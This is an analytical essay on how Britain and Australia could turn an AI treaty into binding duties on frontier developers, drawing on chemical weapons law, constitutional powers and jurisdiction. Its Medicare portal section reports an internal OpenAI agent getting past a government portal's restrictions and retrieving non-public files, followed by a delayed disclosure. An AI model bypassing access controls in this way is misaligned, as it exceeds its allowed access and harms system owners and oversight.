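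A few treaties come close to binding companies directly. The international convention on oil pollution makes the owner of a tanker liable for damage from a spill, although in dualist countries victims rely on the statute that implements it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine the deep seabed must have a state to sponsor it and a contract with the International Seabed Authority. A special chamber of an international tribunal can hear disputes about the contract. Mining companies accept these international duties because they cannot lawfully get the minerals otherwise.

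Supporters of direct duties can point out that companies already have rights under international law. Many investment treaties let a foreign company take a government to arbitration, so governments could in principle give companies duties as well. A frontier developer may work in dozens of countries, and a single set of obligations would spare it conflicting national rules and leave fewer gaps between them. Campaigners have made similar arguments in UN negotiations on a business and human rights treaty, which began after a vote in 2014, but the drafts have concentrated on what states must require of companies.

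The main objection is that an international body has no police. It would need the help of national courts and officials to shut down a data centre or seize a developer's money, and in a dualist country those courts and officials would need authority from a statute. Legislators would also have less say over the rules, and a government that had failed to supervise a developer could blame the international body.

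The objections to direct duties are stronger for licensing frontier training runs. Only a few companies can afford such runs, and a national regulator with inspectors and statutory powers could act against one of them faster than a new international court could. Direct duties look more useful for inspection. A developer could sign a contract with an international inspectorate as a condition of its national licence, much as seabed miners contract with the International Seabed Authority. The inspectors could then enforce their right of access through arbitration, and the government could still withdraw the licence.

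## How a treaty obligation becomes a company's legal duty

To make companies carry out a treaty, a government can ask parliament to pass a new Act, or ministers can make regulations or orders under an existing one. A new Act can impose whatever duties the treaty calls for, but it takes parliamentary time. Ministers can make regulations or orders more quickly, but only for the purposes the existing Act allows.

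Parliament has less control over regulations. In Britain most of them take effect unless one House votes to annul them, and the Commons last did that in 1979. Either House of the Australian Parliament can disallow regulations, and in 2017 the threat of disallowance stopped the extradition treaty with China.

### Legislating before ratifying

When a treaty needs new law, British and Australian governments normally get the legislation through parliament before they ratify. According to the Parliament of Australia, the Imperial Conference of 1923 left each government in the Empire to decide whether it needed legislation or parliamentary approval before ratifying. MPs now tend to assume that the legislation comes first. In UK Parliament's *International Claims Commission* (2026), for example, an MP asks when ministers will introduce "the legislation required to ratify" a convention on compensation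 claims for Ukraine.

Unlike CRAG or a JSCOT inquiry, the practice of passing any necessary legislation before ratifying a treaty gives parliament a real veto over treaties that need new law, because a government that follows it cannot ratify if parliament rejects the bill. In 1907 Britain signed a convention to create an international court for disputes over ships captured in war. In December 1911 the House of Lords rejected the Naval Prize Bill, which the government needed to pass before it could ratify, and Britain never ratified the convention.

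Ministers can avoid the veto by breaking with the practice and ratifying before the legislation passes, which risks putting the country in breach of the treaty. They can also decide that existing law is already good enough to carry out the treaty, which is much easier when the treaty is vaguely worded.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention at the factory gate

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in January 1993, is a useful precedent for an AI treaty. It bans some conduct outright but lets private industry do closely related work under supervision. Article VII requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the treaty forbids the party itself to do.

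Both countries legislated before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, which administers Australia's Act, reports in *Status of CWC implementation in Australia* that Parliament passed the Act on 25 February 1994 and the government ratified in May. The British Act became law on 3 April 1996, and the UK ratified on 13 May.

A British factory might use thiodiglycol to make inks or dyes, but the chemical can also be used to make mustard gas. Under section 23 of the UK's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, ministers can make regulations requiring certain kinds of company to identify themselves to the government. Section 22 lets a minister serve a notice on the factory's owner demanding any information the government needs for the purposes of the treaty. If the owner ignores the notice without a reasonable excuse, a court can impose a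 fine. Anyone who knowingly gives a false answer can go to prison for up to two years.

Officials contact about 350 organisations each year to collect this information, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. They send a national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. How closely the OPCW supervises a factory depends on the chemical and the amount. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* gives these annual thresholds:

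| Chemical | Site must make its own declaration | OPCW may inspect routinely |
|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, such as amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Precursors in Schedule 2, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene (production only) | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A factory that used five tonnes of thiodiglycol a year would have to declare it but would not face routine inspections. An AI treaty could copy this design by requiring developers to report training runs above one computing threshold and admit inspectors above a higher one.

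Suppose the factory uses 20 tonnes and the OPCW chooses to inspect it. The treaty's verification annex, reproduced in Acts Online's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, gives inspectors "unimpeded access to the inspection site". In a dualist country, the treaty alone would not give them a legal right to enter. Under section 25 of the British Act, a minister issues an authorisation that names the inspectors, describes the area and gives them, in British law, the rights of entry that the annex confers. A police officer helping them may use reasonable force. The occupier can ask to see a copy of the authorisation, but nobody can challenge it in court until the inspection is over. Anyone who wilfully obstructs the inspectors commits an offence and faces a fine.

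Stricter rules apply to the nerve agents and other chemicals in Schedule 1. A company needs a licence to make, hold or use them, and the minister can set its terms and later vary or revoke it. Making or using a chemical weapon carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A minister who reasonably believes that a building is a chemical weapons production facility can order its owner to destroy or alter it. If the owner refuses, officials can obtain a warrant, enter by force and do the work themselves.

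Australia relies more on permits. According to ASNO's *Australian legal obligations*, a plant needs one for any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical and for larger amounts of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals. It must apply at least 21 days before it starts work, and the permit lasts up to a year before renewal. The factory using five tonnes of thiodiglycol would need the government's permission in Australia, but in Britain it would only have to declare what it was doing. Under section 9 of Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, an employee's conduct on a company's behalf generally counts as the company's own unless the company took reasonable precautions to prevent it.

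ASNO has surveyed more than 3,000 Australian organisations since 1995 and found about 150 with relevant facilities. In June 2024 Australia had 35 declarable facilities, and the OPCW had carried out 72 inspections. ASNO's *Output 1.5*, part of an annual report, describes a routine inspection hosted by a private company, Clariant (Australia).

Neither government seems to have needed heavy penalties to get companies to cooperate. When a Melbourne plant kept sending in its reports late, ASNO inspected it, and the reports have arrived on time since. The British guidance lists three past prosecutions and penalties, for producing a chemical weapon, a ricin plot and exporting without a licence. None was for a missed declaration or an obstructed inspection. But chemical companies have little to gain by hiding a tonne of solvent, while a frontier developer might gain a lead worth billions by hiding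 a training run. A fine for obstruction would do little to deter that developer, so an AI Act would probably need much larger penalties, or a power to close a data centre comparable to the power to destroy a chemical weapons factory.

Governments have also kept the system up to date without passing new Acts. According to ASNO, Australia amended its regulations in June 2020 to control four more chemicals or families of chemicals, after the treaty's parties had extended their list. Parliament had prepared for this in 1994 by defining the Convention to include any amendment that Australia accepted and set out in regulations. An AI Act could let ministers update a computing threshold in the same way. Australia also used older law where it could. For example, importers of the listed chemicals need permits under customs regulations dating from 1956.

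The precedent's weakness is that it was slow. The treaty entered into force on 29 April 1997, more than four years after signature, and Australia's Act did not come fully into effect until then. Inspections of ordinary organic chemical plants could not begin for another three years. A government worried about AI could bring its Act into force before the treaty. This would raise no constitutional difficulty in Britain, but in Australia it might depend on which powers the federal Parliament had used to pass the Act.

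### How a treaty can enlarge federal power in Australia

The UK Parliament can legislate on any subject, so a treaty adds nothing to its power. But a treaty can give UK ministers more power over the devolved governments. Under the Scotland Act 1998, for example, UK ministers can order Scottish ministers to carry out the UK's international obligations.

Australia's federal Parliament can legislate only on subjects the Constitution gives it, most of them listed in section 51. The states control much of the rest. Section 51(xxix) lets the federal Parliament make laws about "external affairs", and lawyers disagreed from the start about how far this power went. In 1902 the Attorney-General, Alfred Deakin, advised that the federal government should seek the states' agreement before carrying out a convention on sanitation, because the convention might affect their laws. But four years later a later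 Attorney-General, Isaac Isaacs, advised that Parliament could implement a treaty even on a subject otherwise outside its power.

The High Court moved towards Isaacs's view in 1936, in a case about a pilot named Henry who had flown without a licence. The federal government had made its licensing regulations to carry out an international convention on air navigation. The Court held that Parliament could implement the convention, but it struck down the regulations because they departed too far from its requirements.

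The power became far more important in the 1980s. John Koowarta, an Aboriginal man from Queensland, and a group of others wanted to run a cattle station. A federal commission had agreed to buy the lease for them, but the state government refused to allow the transfer because it opposed Aboriginal ownership of large areas of land. Koowarta sued under the Racial Discrimination Act 1975, which implemented a UN convention. Queensland argued that the federal Parliament had no power to pass the Act. In *Koowarta v Bjelke-Petersen* (1982), the High Court upheld the Act by four to three. One of the four, Justice Stephen, did so only because racial discrimination was a matter of international concern, so it remained unclear whether Parliament could implement a treaty on any subject.

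The *Tasmanian Dam* case settled most of that question in 1983. Tasmania wanted to dam the Gordon River, and the federal Parliament had passed a law under the World Heritage Convention to stop it. By four to three again, the Court held that Parliament could legislate to carry out Australia's treaty obligations whether or not their subject was of international concern. But such a law had to be a reasonable means of carrying out the treaty, and the judges struck down some provisions of this one.

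In *Victoria v Commonwealth* (1996), also known as the *Industrial Relations Act* case, the Court explained how closely a law must follow the treaty it implements. Three states had challenged national rules on minimum wages, equal pay, parental leave and dismissal, which the federal government had introduced by relying on international labour conventions. The Court upheld most of the rules. It held that a treaty must be specific enough to show its parties what general course to take, and that the law must be reasonably capable of being seen as appropriate and adapted to carrying out the treaty. Parliament could implement a treaty in part, provided that the result was still consistent with the whole.

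The rules on dismissal show the limit. The labour convention required an employer to have a valid reason for dismissing someone. The Act also banned dismissals that were "harsh, unjust or unreasonable", even if the employer had a valid reason. The Court held that the convention did not support this extra protection.

A treaty that required a licence for training runs above a stated threshold would easily be specific enough to support a federal licensing Act, but one in which governments only promised to encourage safe AI probably would not. Parliament also could not use a treaty about the largest training runs to require a licence for every chatbot.

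Critics object that the external affairs power lets ministers enlarge the federal Parliament's powers by signing treaties. Chief Justice Gibbs, who dissented in both *Koowarta* and *Tasmanian Dam*, feared that the power would leave the states with no subject secure from federal legislation. The framers removed the word "treaties" from the clause, and some lawyers rely on that change, but the framers seem to have been deferring to Britain rather than protecting the states. Sir Anthony Mason, who was in the majority in both cases, argued that Australia must be "fully equipped to play its part on the international stage". Gibbs's worry has more force, although the Court has said that a government cannot use a sham treaty to gain power, and Parliament must still pass the law.

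#### Would AI rules need a treaty?

Australia's Parliament probably would not need a treaty to make most AI rules, because section 51(xx) of the Constitution also lets it make laws about foreign corporations and about Australian companies that trade or provide finance. Those categories cover nearly every frontier developer. In 2005 the Howard government used this power to rebuild national employment law, having largely abandoned the treaty basis its Labor predecessor had relied on. The states challenged the new law, known as Work Choices, and the High Court upheld it by five to two in November 2006. The majority read the power as covering a corporation's activities, its business and its relations with its employees.

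After *Work Choices*, a federal Act could require an American developer to obtain a licence before training a model in Australia, or an Australian company to report a serious incident. The government plans to introduce legislation for national AI standards in early 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), so it evidently doesn't think it must wait for a treaty.

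The corporations power would not obviously reach a partnership, a state government agency, a non-profit laboratory that sold nothing or an individual who modified a model. A university might count as a trading corporation, but its lawyers could dispute that. Parliament could cover some of these cases with its powers over telecommunications, interstate and foreign trade, and defence. A sufficiently specific treaty would let it cover more, because a law implementing the treaty could apply to anyone.

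The Chemical Weapons Act relies on several constitutional powers. Section 11 applies the Act as far as necessary to carry out the treaty, and separately to chemicals held by trading or foreign corporations and to chemicals in interstate or foreign trade. If a court had rejected one basis, the Act could have continued to operate on the others. Drafters of an AI Act would have another reason to combine powers. If Australia withdrew from the treaty, a law based only on the treaty would probably lose its constitutional support, so ministers could end developers' duties without asking Parliament to repeal the law. Relying on the corporations power as well would keep the law in force for most developers.

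### What ministers could already do

Ministers in both countries have broad security powers, but the two parliaments created them for other purposes. Several would let ministers control chips, models or money crossing the border, or the ownership of a laboratory. They are much less useful against a domestic company that wants to train a large model on equipment it already owns.

Export control powers would be the easiest to use for an AI treaty that restricted transfers of advanced models. Britain's Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers regulate the export of goods and the transfer of technology abroad, including by electronic means. A control must normally serve a purpose listed in the Act, but section 5 also lets ministers impose controls to give effect to any international obligation. Ratification would not itself bind a developer, but it could give ministers a new legal ground for making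 an order that did. If Britain had agreed to require a licence before the weights of dangerous models could leave the country, ministers might well be able to impose that requirement without a new Act.

The Act also prevents these controls from restricting ordinary scientific communication, or the publication of information, more than is necessary. Ministers who wanted to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights would therefore have to show that a ban was needed. More importantly, training a model in London and using it there is not an export. Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 similarly focuses on transfers of controlled technology to foreigners, although since 2024 it has also covered some that take place inside Australia.

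Ministers might be able to use import controls to regulate AI training itself, because both countries depend on foreign AI chips. Britain still controls imports under a statute that Parliament passed at the start of war in September 1939, and Australia's customs legislation lets the government prohibit imports or require permits for them. In principle, ministers could require a developer to obtain a permit for each large shipment of chips and attach conditions on their use. A developer would have good grounds to challenge such a scheme if ministers used customs law to regulate AI generally. The permits would also not cover chips already in the country, and trading partners might complain that the scheme broke world trade rules.

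Sanctions are harsher but narrower. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, British ministers can make regulations to comply with an international obligation or for purposes such as national security. The regulations can freeze assets and restrict trade, and ministers have used them against a British citizen, the blogger Graham Phillips, who promoted Russia's war in Ukraine. A minister might freeze the assets of a company that supplied AI to a hostile military. But the Act allows only certain kinds of sanction, and ministers could not use it to set up a licensing system for laboratories. Australia's Autonomous Sanctions Act 2011 is aimed mainly at influencing people and governments abroad, so it would be an even poorer basis for regulating a laboratory in Sydney.

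A government can attach lasting conditions to an investment if it has the power to block the deal. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone buying a large stake in certain AI companies must notify the government first. Ministers can also examine purchases of assets such as intellectual property. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. In Australia the Treasurer can block a foreign acquisition that is contrary to the national interest, and that test is broad enough to allow some safety conditions. If an American developer bought an Australian data centre company, the Treasurer could plausibly require it to admit safety inspectors. But neither government could use these powers on a laboratory that grew without a qualifying acquisition.

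Critical infrastructure laws apply more directly to data centres. Under Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, some data storage and processing businesses must report serious cyber incidents within 12 hours and less serious ones within 72. A minister can order the operator of a critical asset to do or stop doing something, but normally only after the security service has found a risk to national security. The government can also intervene during some serious incidents. The Act mostly covers data centres that serve governments or other critical businesses, so a developer's private training cluster could fall outside it. Britain's equivalent 2018 regulations concentrated on essential services such as energy and water. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, extended the rules to large data centres and let ministers issue directions on national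 security grounds. A direction under such a law would have to respond to a security threat, and a minister could not use it to license all large training runs.

In an emergency, British ministers have much stronger powers under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They can make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law is not enough. These regulations can prohibit particular activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property, so they could probably stop a training run that was about to cause a catastrophe. They lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. No government has ever made any, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Australia has no close federal equivalent. Its National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 mainly makes it easier for ministers to use powers they already have under other Acts.

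A government that had ratified an AI treaty could therefore carry out some of it immediately, especially rules on exporting models or chips. Permanent licensing, routine inspections and compulsory safety tests would almost certainly need a new Act in each country.

### A treaty that lets governments choose

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires much less than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article 3(1)(b) obliges each party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies' use and development of AI, in a way that fits the treaty's purpose (Council of Europe, 2024). A party can apply the treaty's main principles and obligations to companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

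The Dutch government's treaty database contains three such declarations. Norway and the EU said they would apply the main obligations to private companies, with the EU relying on its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but didn't say what they would be. Both choices are valid, so two companies doing the same thing in different countries could have quite different duties under the same treaty.

The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. It also excludes most research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier AI developer could therefore argue that the convention has little to do with a dangerous model it is still training. Governments must exchange relevant information about risks that arise in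 research, but that duty does not fall on the developer.

Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and for most private activity to limit the treaty's effect. Private activity is not fully exempt, since governments must do something about its risks, but other governments would find it hard to prove that a party had done too little. Each party reports on its measures within two years of joining and then periodically. It must also have an independent body to oversee compliance. However, the parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and no court has automatic jurisdiction. A party can leave on a little over three months' notice.

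The same flexibility makes the convention easier to join, which may be useful when governments have agreed on so little about AI. Hoxtell also considers it a strength because general principles can outlast particular technologies. The design is reasonable for a treaty meant to protect human rights across hundreds of uses of AI, but it would leave the most important decisions to each government if the treaty were meant to stop a handful of companies from training dangerous models.

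#### Who will ratify next?

At least three of the four ratifications the convention still needs must come from member states of the Council of Europe, and the way the EU joined in May 2026 makes those three harder to get. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the subject falls within the Union's exclusive competence, so only the Union should become a party. Its 27 member states, which all belong to the Council of Europe, are therefore not expected to ratify separately, though they might later if the Union fails to get enough votes in the body that oversees the convention. For now, the three ratifications have to come from the other 19 members, 15 of which have signed. Britain is one of the 15, so its decision could affect when the convention enters into force for everyone.

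British ministers have avoided saying when the UK will ratify the convention. In the House of Lords' *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), held on 3 February, Lord Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify it and how it would be implemented. The minister, Lord Leong, replied by listing the international organisations that Britain works with. When a peer asked again on 23 June, the minister who answered said the convention gave governments "broad discretion" over implementation, including through sector-led regulation, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain already relies on separate regulators for each sector.

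This answer suggests that the government might ratify without passing a new AI law. The peer had reminded the minister of an earlier government statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" after ratification, but ministers could strengthen guidance or regulations without a bill. Parliament would then have no implementing bill to reject or amend, so it would lose its practical veto, and frontier developers might notice no change.

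Australia helped negotiate the convention and can sign it without an invitation, but has not signed. When the treaty opened for signature in September 2024, the Lowy Institute published an argument that signing could push Australia towards stronger limits on how public bodies use AI. Australia could join with a reservation available to federal countries, which would let it take on the obligations consistently with the division of power between the federal government and the states. The federal government would still have to apply the treaty to itself.

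Ratifying the convention would probably give the federal Parliament little extra power over frontier developers. Some of its provisions, such as those on oversight and on identifying AI-generated content, may be specific enough to support legislation under the external affairs power. But a court could easily find that a law licensing training runs was not a reasonable way of implementing a treaty that leaves most unreleased research outside its scope. Parliament would instead have to rely on the corporations power, which it can already use without a treaty.

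## Which governments can reach a frontier AI developer

Australia's federal Parliament can make laws about foreign corporations, so it could regulate how an American company trains its models. But if the company's staff and computers are all in Texas, Australian inspectors have no right to enter its premises, and American courts probably would not enforce an Australian fine.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

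International law separates a state's power to make a rule about conduct from its power to enforce the rule by searching buildings, seizing property or arresting people. The leading case is the *Lotus*, from 1927. A French steamer had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch after he arrived in Istanbul. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that international law allowed the prosecution. The Court said that states have wide freedom to make laws about events abroad, but may not exercise their power on another state's territory without permission.

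A state can regulate a developer on three main grounds. The first is territory, which covers data centres and offices within its borders, including those of foreign companies. The second is nationality, which lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they act. Under Britain's Bribery Act 2010, a British company can commit an offence by failing to prevent a bribe that someone pays on its behalf in another country. Third, states claim power over conduct abroad that has serious effects at home. American courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels on this basis since 1945.

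When these claims overlap, a company may receive contradictory orders. In 1982 the United States tried to stop foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign firms using American technology, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. British ministers ordered several firms in Britain to fulfil their contracts anyway, using a 1980 statute that Parliament had passed to resist such orders. The United States lifted the ban that November.

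A state may struggle to enforce a rule even after establishing its right to make it. In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company, about £7.5 million for collecting images of people in Britain to build a facial recognition database. Clearview argued that British law did not apply to it, and in October 2025 a tribunal ruled that it did. But Clearview has no office in Britain, and American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines.

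### Where the developers are

Most frontier developers are American by every test. The table gives the position of some of the best known.

| Developer | Parent company incorporated in | Main laboratories | Main data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | San Francisco | United States |
| Anthropic | United States | San Francisco | United States |
| Google DeepMind | United States | London and California | Mostly United States |
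| Meta | United States | California | United States |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | United States | California | Tennessee |
| Mistral | France | Paris | Mostly France |
| DeepSeek | China | Hangzhou | Mostly China |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | Hangzhou | Mostly China |

Alibaba shows why incorporation can mislead. The Cayman Islands could in theory regulate its parent company, but the researchers and computers are in China.

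Google DeepMind is the hardest case and the most important one for Britain. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023. The combined laboratory is headquartered in London, but its American parent, Alphabet, controls its budget and most of its computing power. Britain is therefore a home state for part of the work on Google's Gemini models. Under a suitable Act, a minister could inspect the London laboratory, require it to hold a licence or order its researchers to stop work.

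The order might not end the training run, because colleagues in California could take it over. It would still disrupt Google's work considerably, since many of the company's leading researchers live in London and could not all move at short notice. Parliament could also forbid DeepMind's British company to take part in unlicensed training abroad. If the US government then told Alphabet to finish the run, Google would face the same kind of conflict as the pipeline suppliers did.

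The Training Treaty, the invented agreement used earlier to compare Britain with Australia, would not cover much of this work. It requires each party to license training on its territory, so if researchers in London controlled a run in an American data centre, Britain would not have to license it. The drafters could fix this by also making each party responsible for runs directed from its territory.

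### What home states and market states can do

A home state with the right statute can stop a training run. Its officials can enter the data centre, ask a court to order the power shut off and prosecute directors who refuse. The developer can try to move abroad, but a frontier data centre takes a year or more to build, and another government would have to accept the developer.

A government can regulate what a developer sells in its country. It can set conditions of sale, fine the company or exclude it from the market. In 2016 an Australian court ordered Valve, an American company that sells computer games online, to pay three million Australian dollars for misleading customers about refunds. Valve had more than two million Australian accounts at the time, although it had no office in the country.

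Excluding a developer from a market can work quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, added privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service about four weeks later. The order changed the product Italians used but gave Italy no control over what OpenAI trained next in the United States.

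Courts in a market state may also hesitate to give orders with effects abroad. After a stabbing in a Sydney church in April 2024, Australia's online safety regulator told the social network X to remove videos of the attack. X hid them from users in Australia, but the regulator wanted them removed worldwide. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order requiring this, partly because other countries would probably ignore it.

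A market state can nevertheless influence production abroad if the producer wants access badly enough. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects foreign medicine factories, and a manufacturer that refuses can lose the right to sell to Americans. A market state could similarly require AI developers to admit its inspectors to their laboratories. More developers would agree if the market were worth more to them. Australia accounts for less than 2% of the world economy, so a developer might well leave if the conditions were expensive.

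#### The European Union's larger market

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example of a market state's approach. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is established. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them against theft and report serious incidents.

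Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU accounts for about a sixth of the world economy, and most large American developers have subsidiaries there, so the Commission would find it much easier to collect a fine than the British regulator did with Clearview.

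Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. The argument applies well to frontier models, which are so expensive to train that a developer is unlikely to build a separate one for Europe. But the developer can still withhold the model from the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new version of Llama there because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable.

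### A model that never leaves the company

The difference between home and market states is greatest when a developer trains a model and uses it only internally, perhaps to write code or do research. If the model is in Texas, the United States can regulate it on grounds of territory and nationality. A market state has no sale to put conditions on. It could regulate employees who used the model from an office on its territory, though the company could cut off their access.

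The EU AI Act mostly does not cover such a model, because it excludes research and development on models before they reach the market. A recital, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, adds that a model used for purely internal processes does not count as on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A developer that used a model to run its public service would therefore struggle to claim this exception, but one that used it to design the next model might succeed.

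A market state could make the sale of one model conditional on how the company handles its other models. Australia, for example, might let OpenAI sell ChatGPT only if OpenAI also kept its unreleased models under proper control. A developer with no customers in Australia could ignore this condition. Australia could object if that developer's model caused harm there, but would need help from the developer's home state to enforce any penalty.

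### The Medicare portal incident

Australia has already had to deal with a cross-border incident caused by an AI developer's internal model. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got past the restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

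The direct harm was small. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data was aggregated and had since been made public (EconoTimes, *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate*, 2026).

The delay in reporting the incident angered ministers more. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, but did not tell Services Australia, which runs the portal, until 10 September, 83 days after the event. It sent the message to a general inbox for the public's security tip-offs, which officials checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

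The government was also slow. Information Age, citing documents that a minister tabled in parliament in November, reports that staff took almost 36 hours to notice the email and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it only nine days after the email arrived. A legal duty to report would have shortened the first delay more than the second, which depended on how agencies passed information to each other.

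The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and was not ready for an incident of this kind.

Nobody has established that OpenAI committed an offence. The Associated Press article *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) said it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. When reporters asked the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason, he did not answer directly. Australia's computer crime laws can apply to conduct abroad that has results in Australia, so territory is probably not the main obstacle to prosecution. But those laws generally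 require a person to have intended the access and known that it was unauthorised, which would be hard to prove if the agent did something its developers had not expected.

OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that staff could now stop training if a model went onto the internet in a way it was not supposed to. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

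### Australia's planned standards

The Australian government had begun preparing AI legislation before it knew about the incident. On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced national standards for AI and a new Office of AI in his department to draft them. In *From Principles to Power Points*, the law firm Clayton Utz read the speech as a signal that access to the Australian market would come with conditions.

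On 10 November Albanese added a plan for an AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier developers. As So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists them, companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
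- allow independent assessment of their models;
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks;
- adapt as standards and technology change.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments and that the regulator could impose "significant penalties". The institute would need to grow to do this work. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) describes it as an advisory body with funding of 29.9 million Australian dollars over four years, not backed by any AI-specific regulation.

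The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. One was to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company took too little care, rather than that it wanted the model to break in. Britain has a similar offence for bribery.

These are still plans. By 10 November the government had not announced the size of the penalties or a firmer date for the bill than early 2027, and it said more consultation would follow. It has also not made clear what developers would have to report. Some accounts of the announcement refer to cybersecurity incidents, while the Associated Press says the duty would include "misaligned behavior", meaning conduct that conflicts with the developer's intentions. If the duty covers only cybersecurity incidents,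 a developer might not have to report an agent that tried to deceive its supervisors but did not break into any systems.

The most important open question is which companies and models the standards would cover. Albanese said they would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. That would include OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT there and is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. If the Act covered all of a company's models, the regulator could penalise it for poor controls on an internal agent in the United States. An Act limited to models on sale in Australia would not have covered the agent that entered the Medicare portal.

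The bill must also pass the Senate, where Labor has no majority. Its chances look reasonable because the parliamentary inquiry had members from both main parties and asked for some stronger measures. In October the inquiry recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Its final report in November supported building frontier training capacity there, with conditions on the companies involved, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*.

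#### Should Australia try to become a home state?

PM&C's review recommended encouraging frontier companies to bring research and training to Australia "in order to maximise leverage". Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. She called copyright law the main barrier to training in Australia.

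Arabia is right that a large data centre would give Australia something it could inspect and, if necessary, shut down. But the government would have to attract the developer first, and a country competing for investment has a reason to keep its conditions light. The developer could also put its least sensitive work in Sydney and keep its most dangerous experiments in Texas. Arabia somewhat overstates the point, since the Valve case shows that a market state can penalise a foreign company that wants customers there.

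The Lowy Institute article suggests that Australia could instead take advantage of having no frontier developers. States that agreed to limit training would need to check each other's compliance, and an inspector from a country with its own laboratories might favour them or steal rivals' secrets. The article proposes testing inspection methods in Australia's 160 data centres, for example by using patterns of electricity use to distinguish training from other computing. This could make Australia useful for verifying a treaty. However, its alliance with the United States would make China cautious, and its inspectors could enter a foreign data centre only with the host state's permission.

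### Britain's choice to seek agreement first

Britain has more direct power over a frontier laboratory than Australia has, but its government has been slower to plan a law. Labour promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law.

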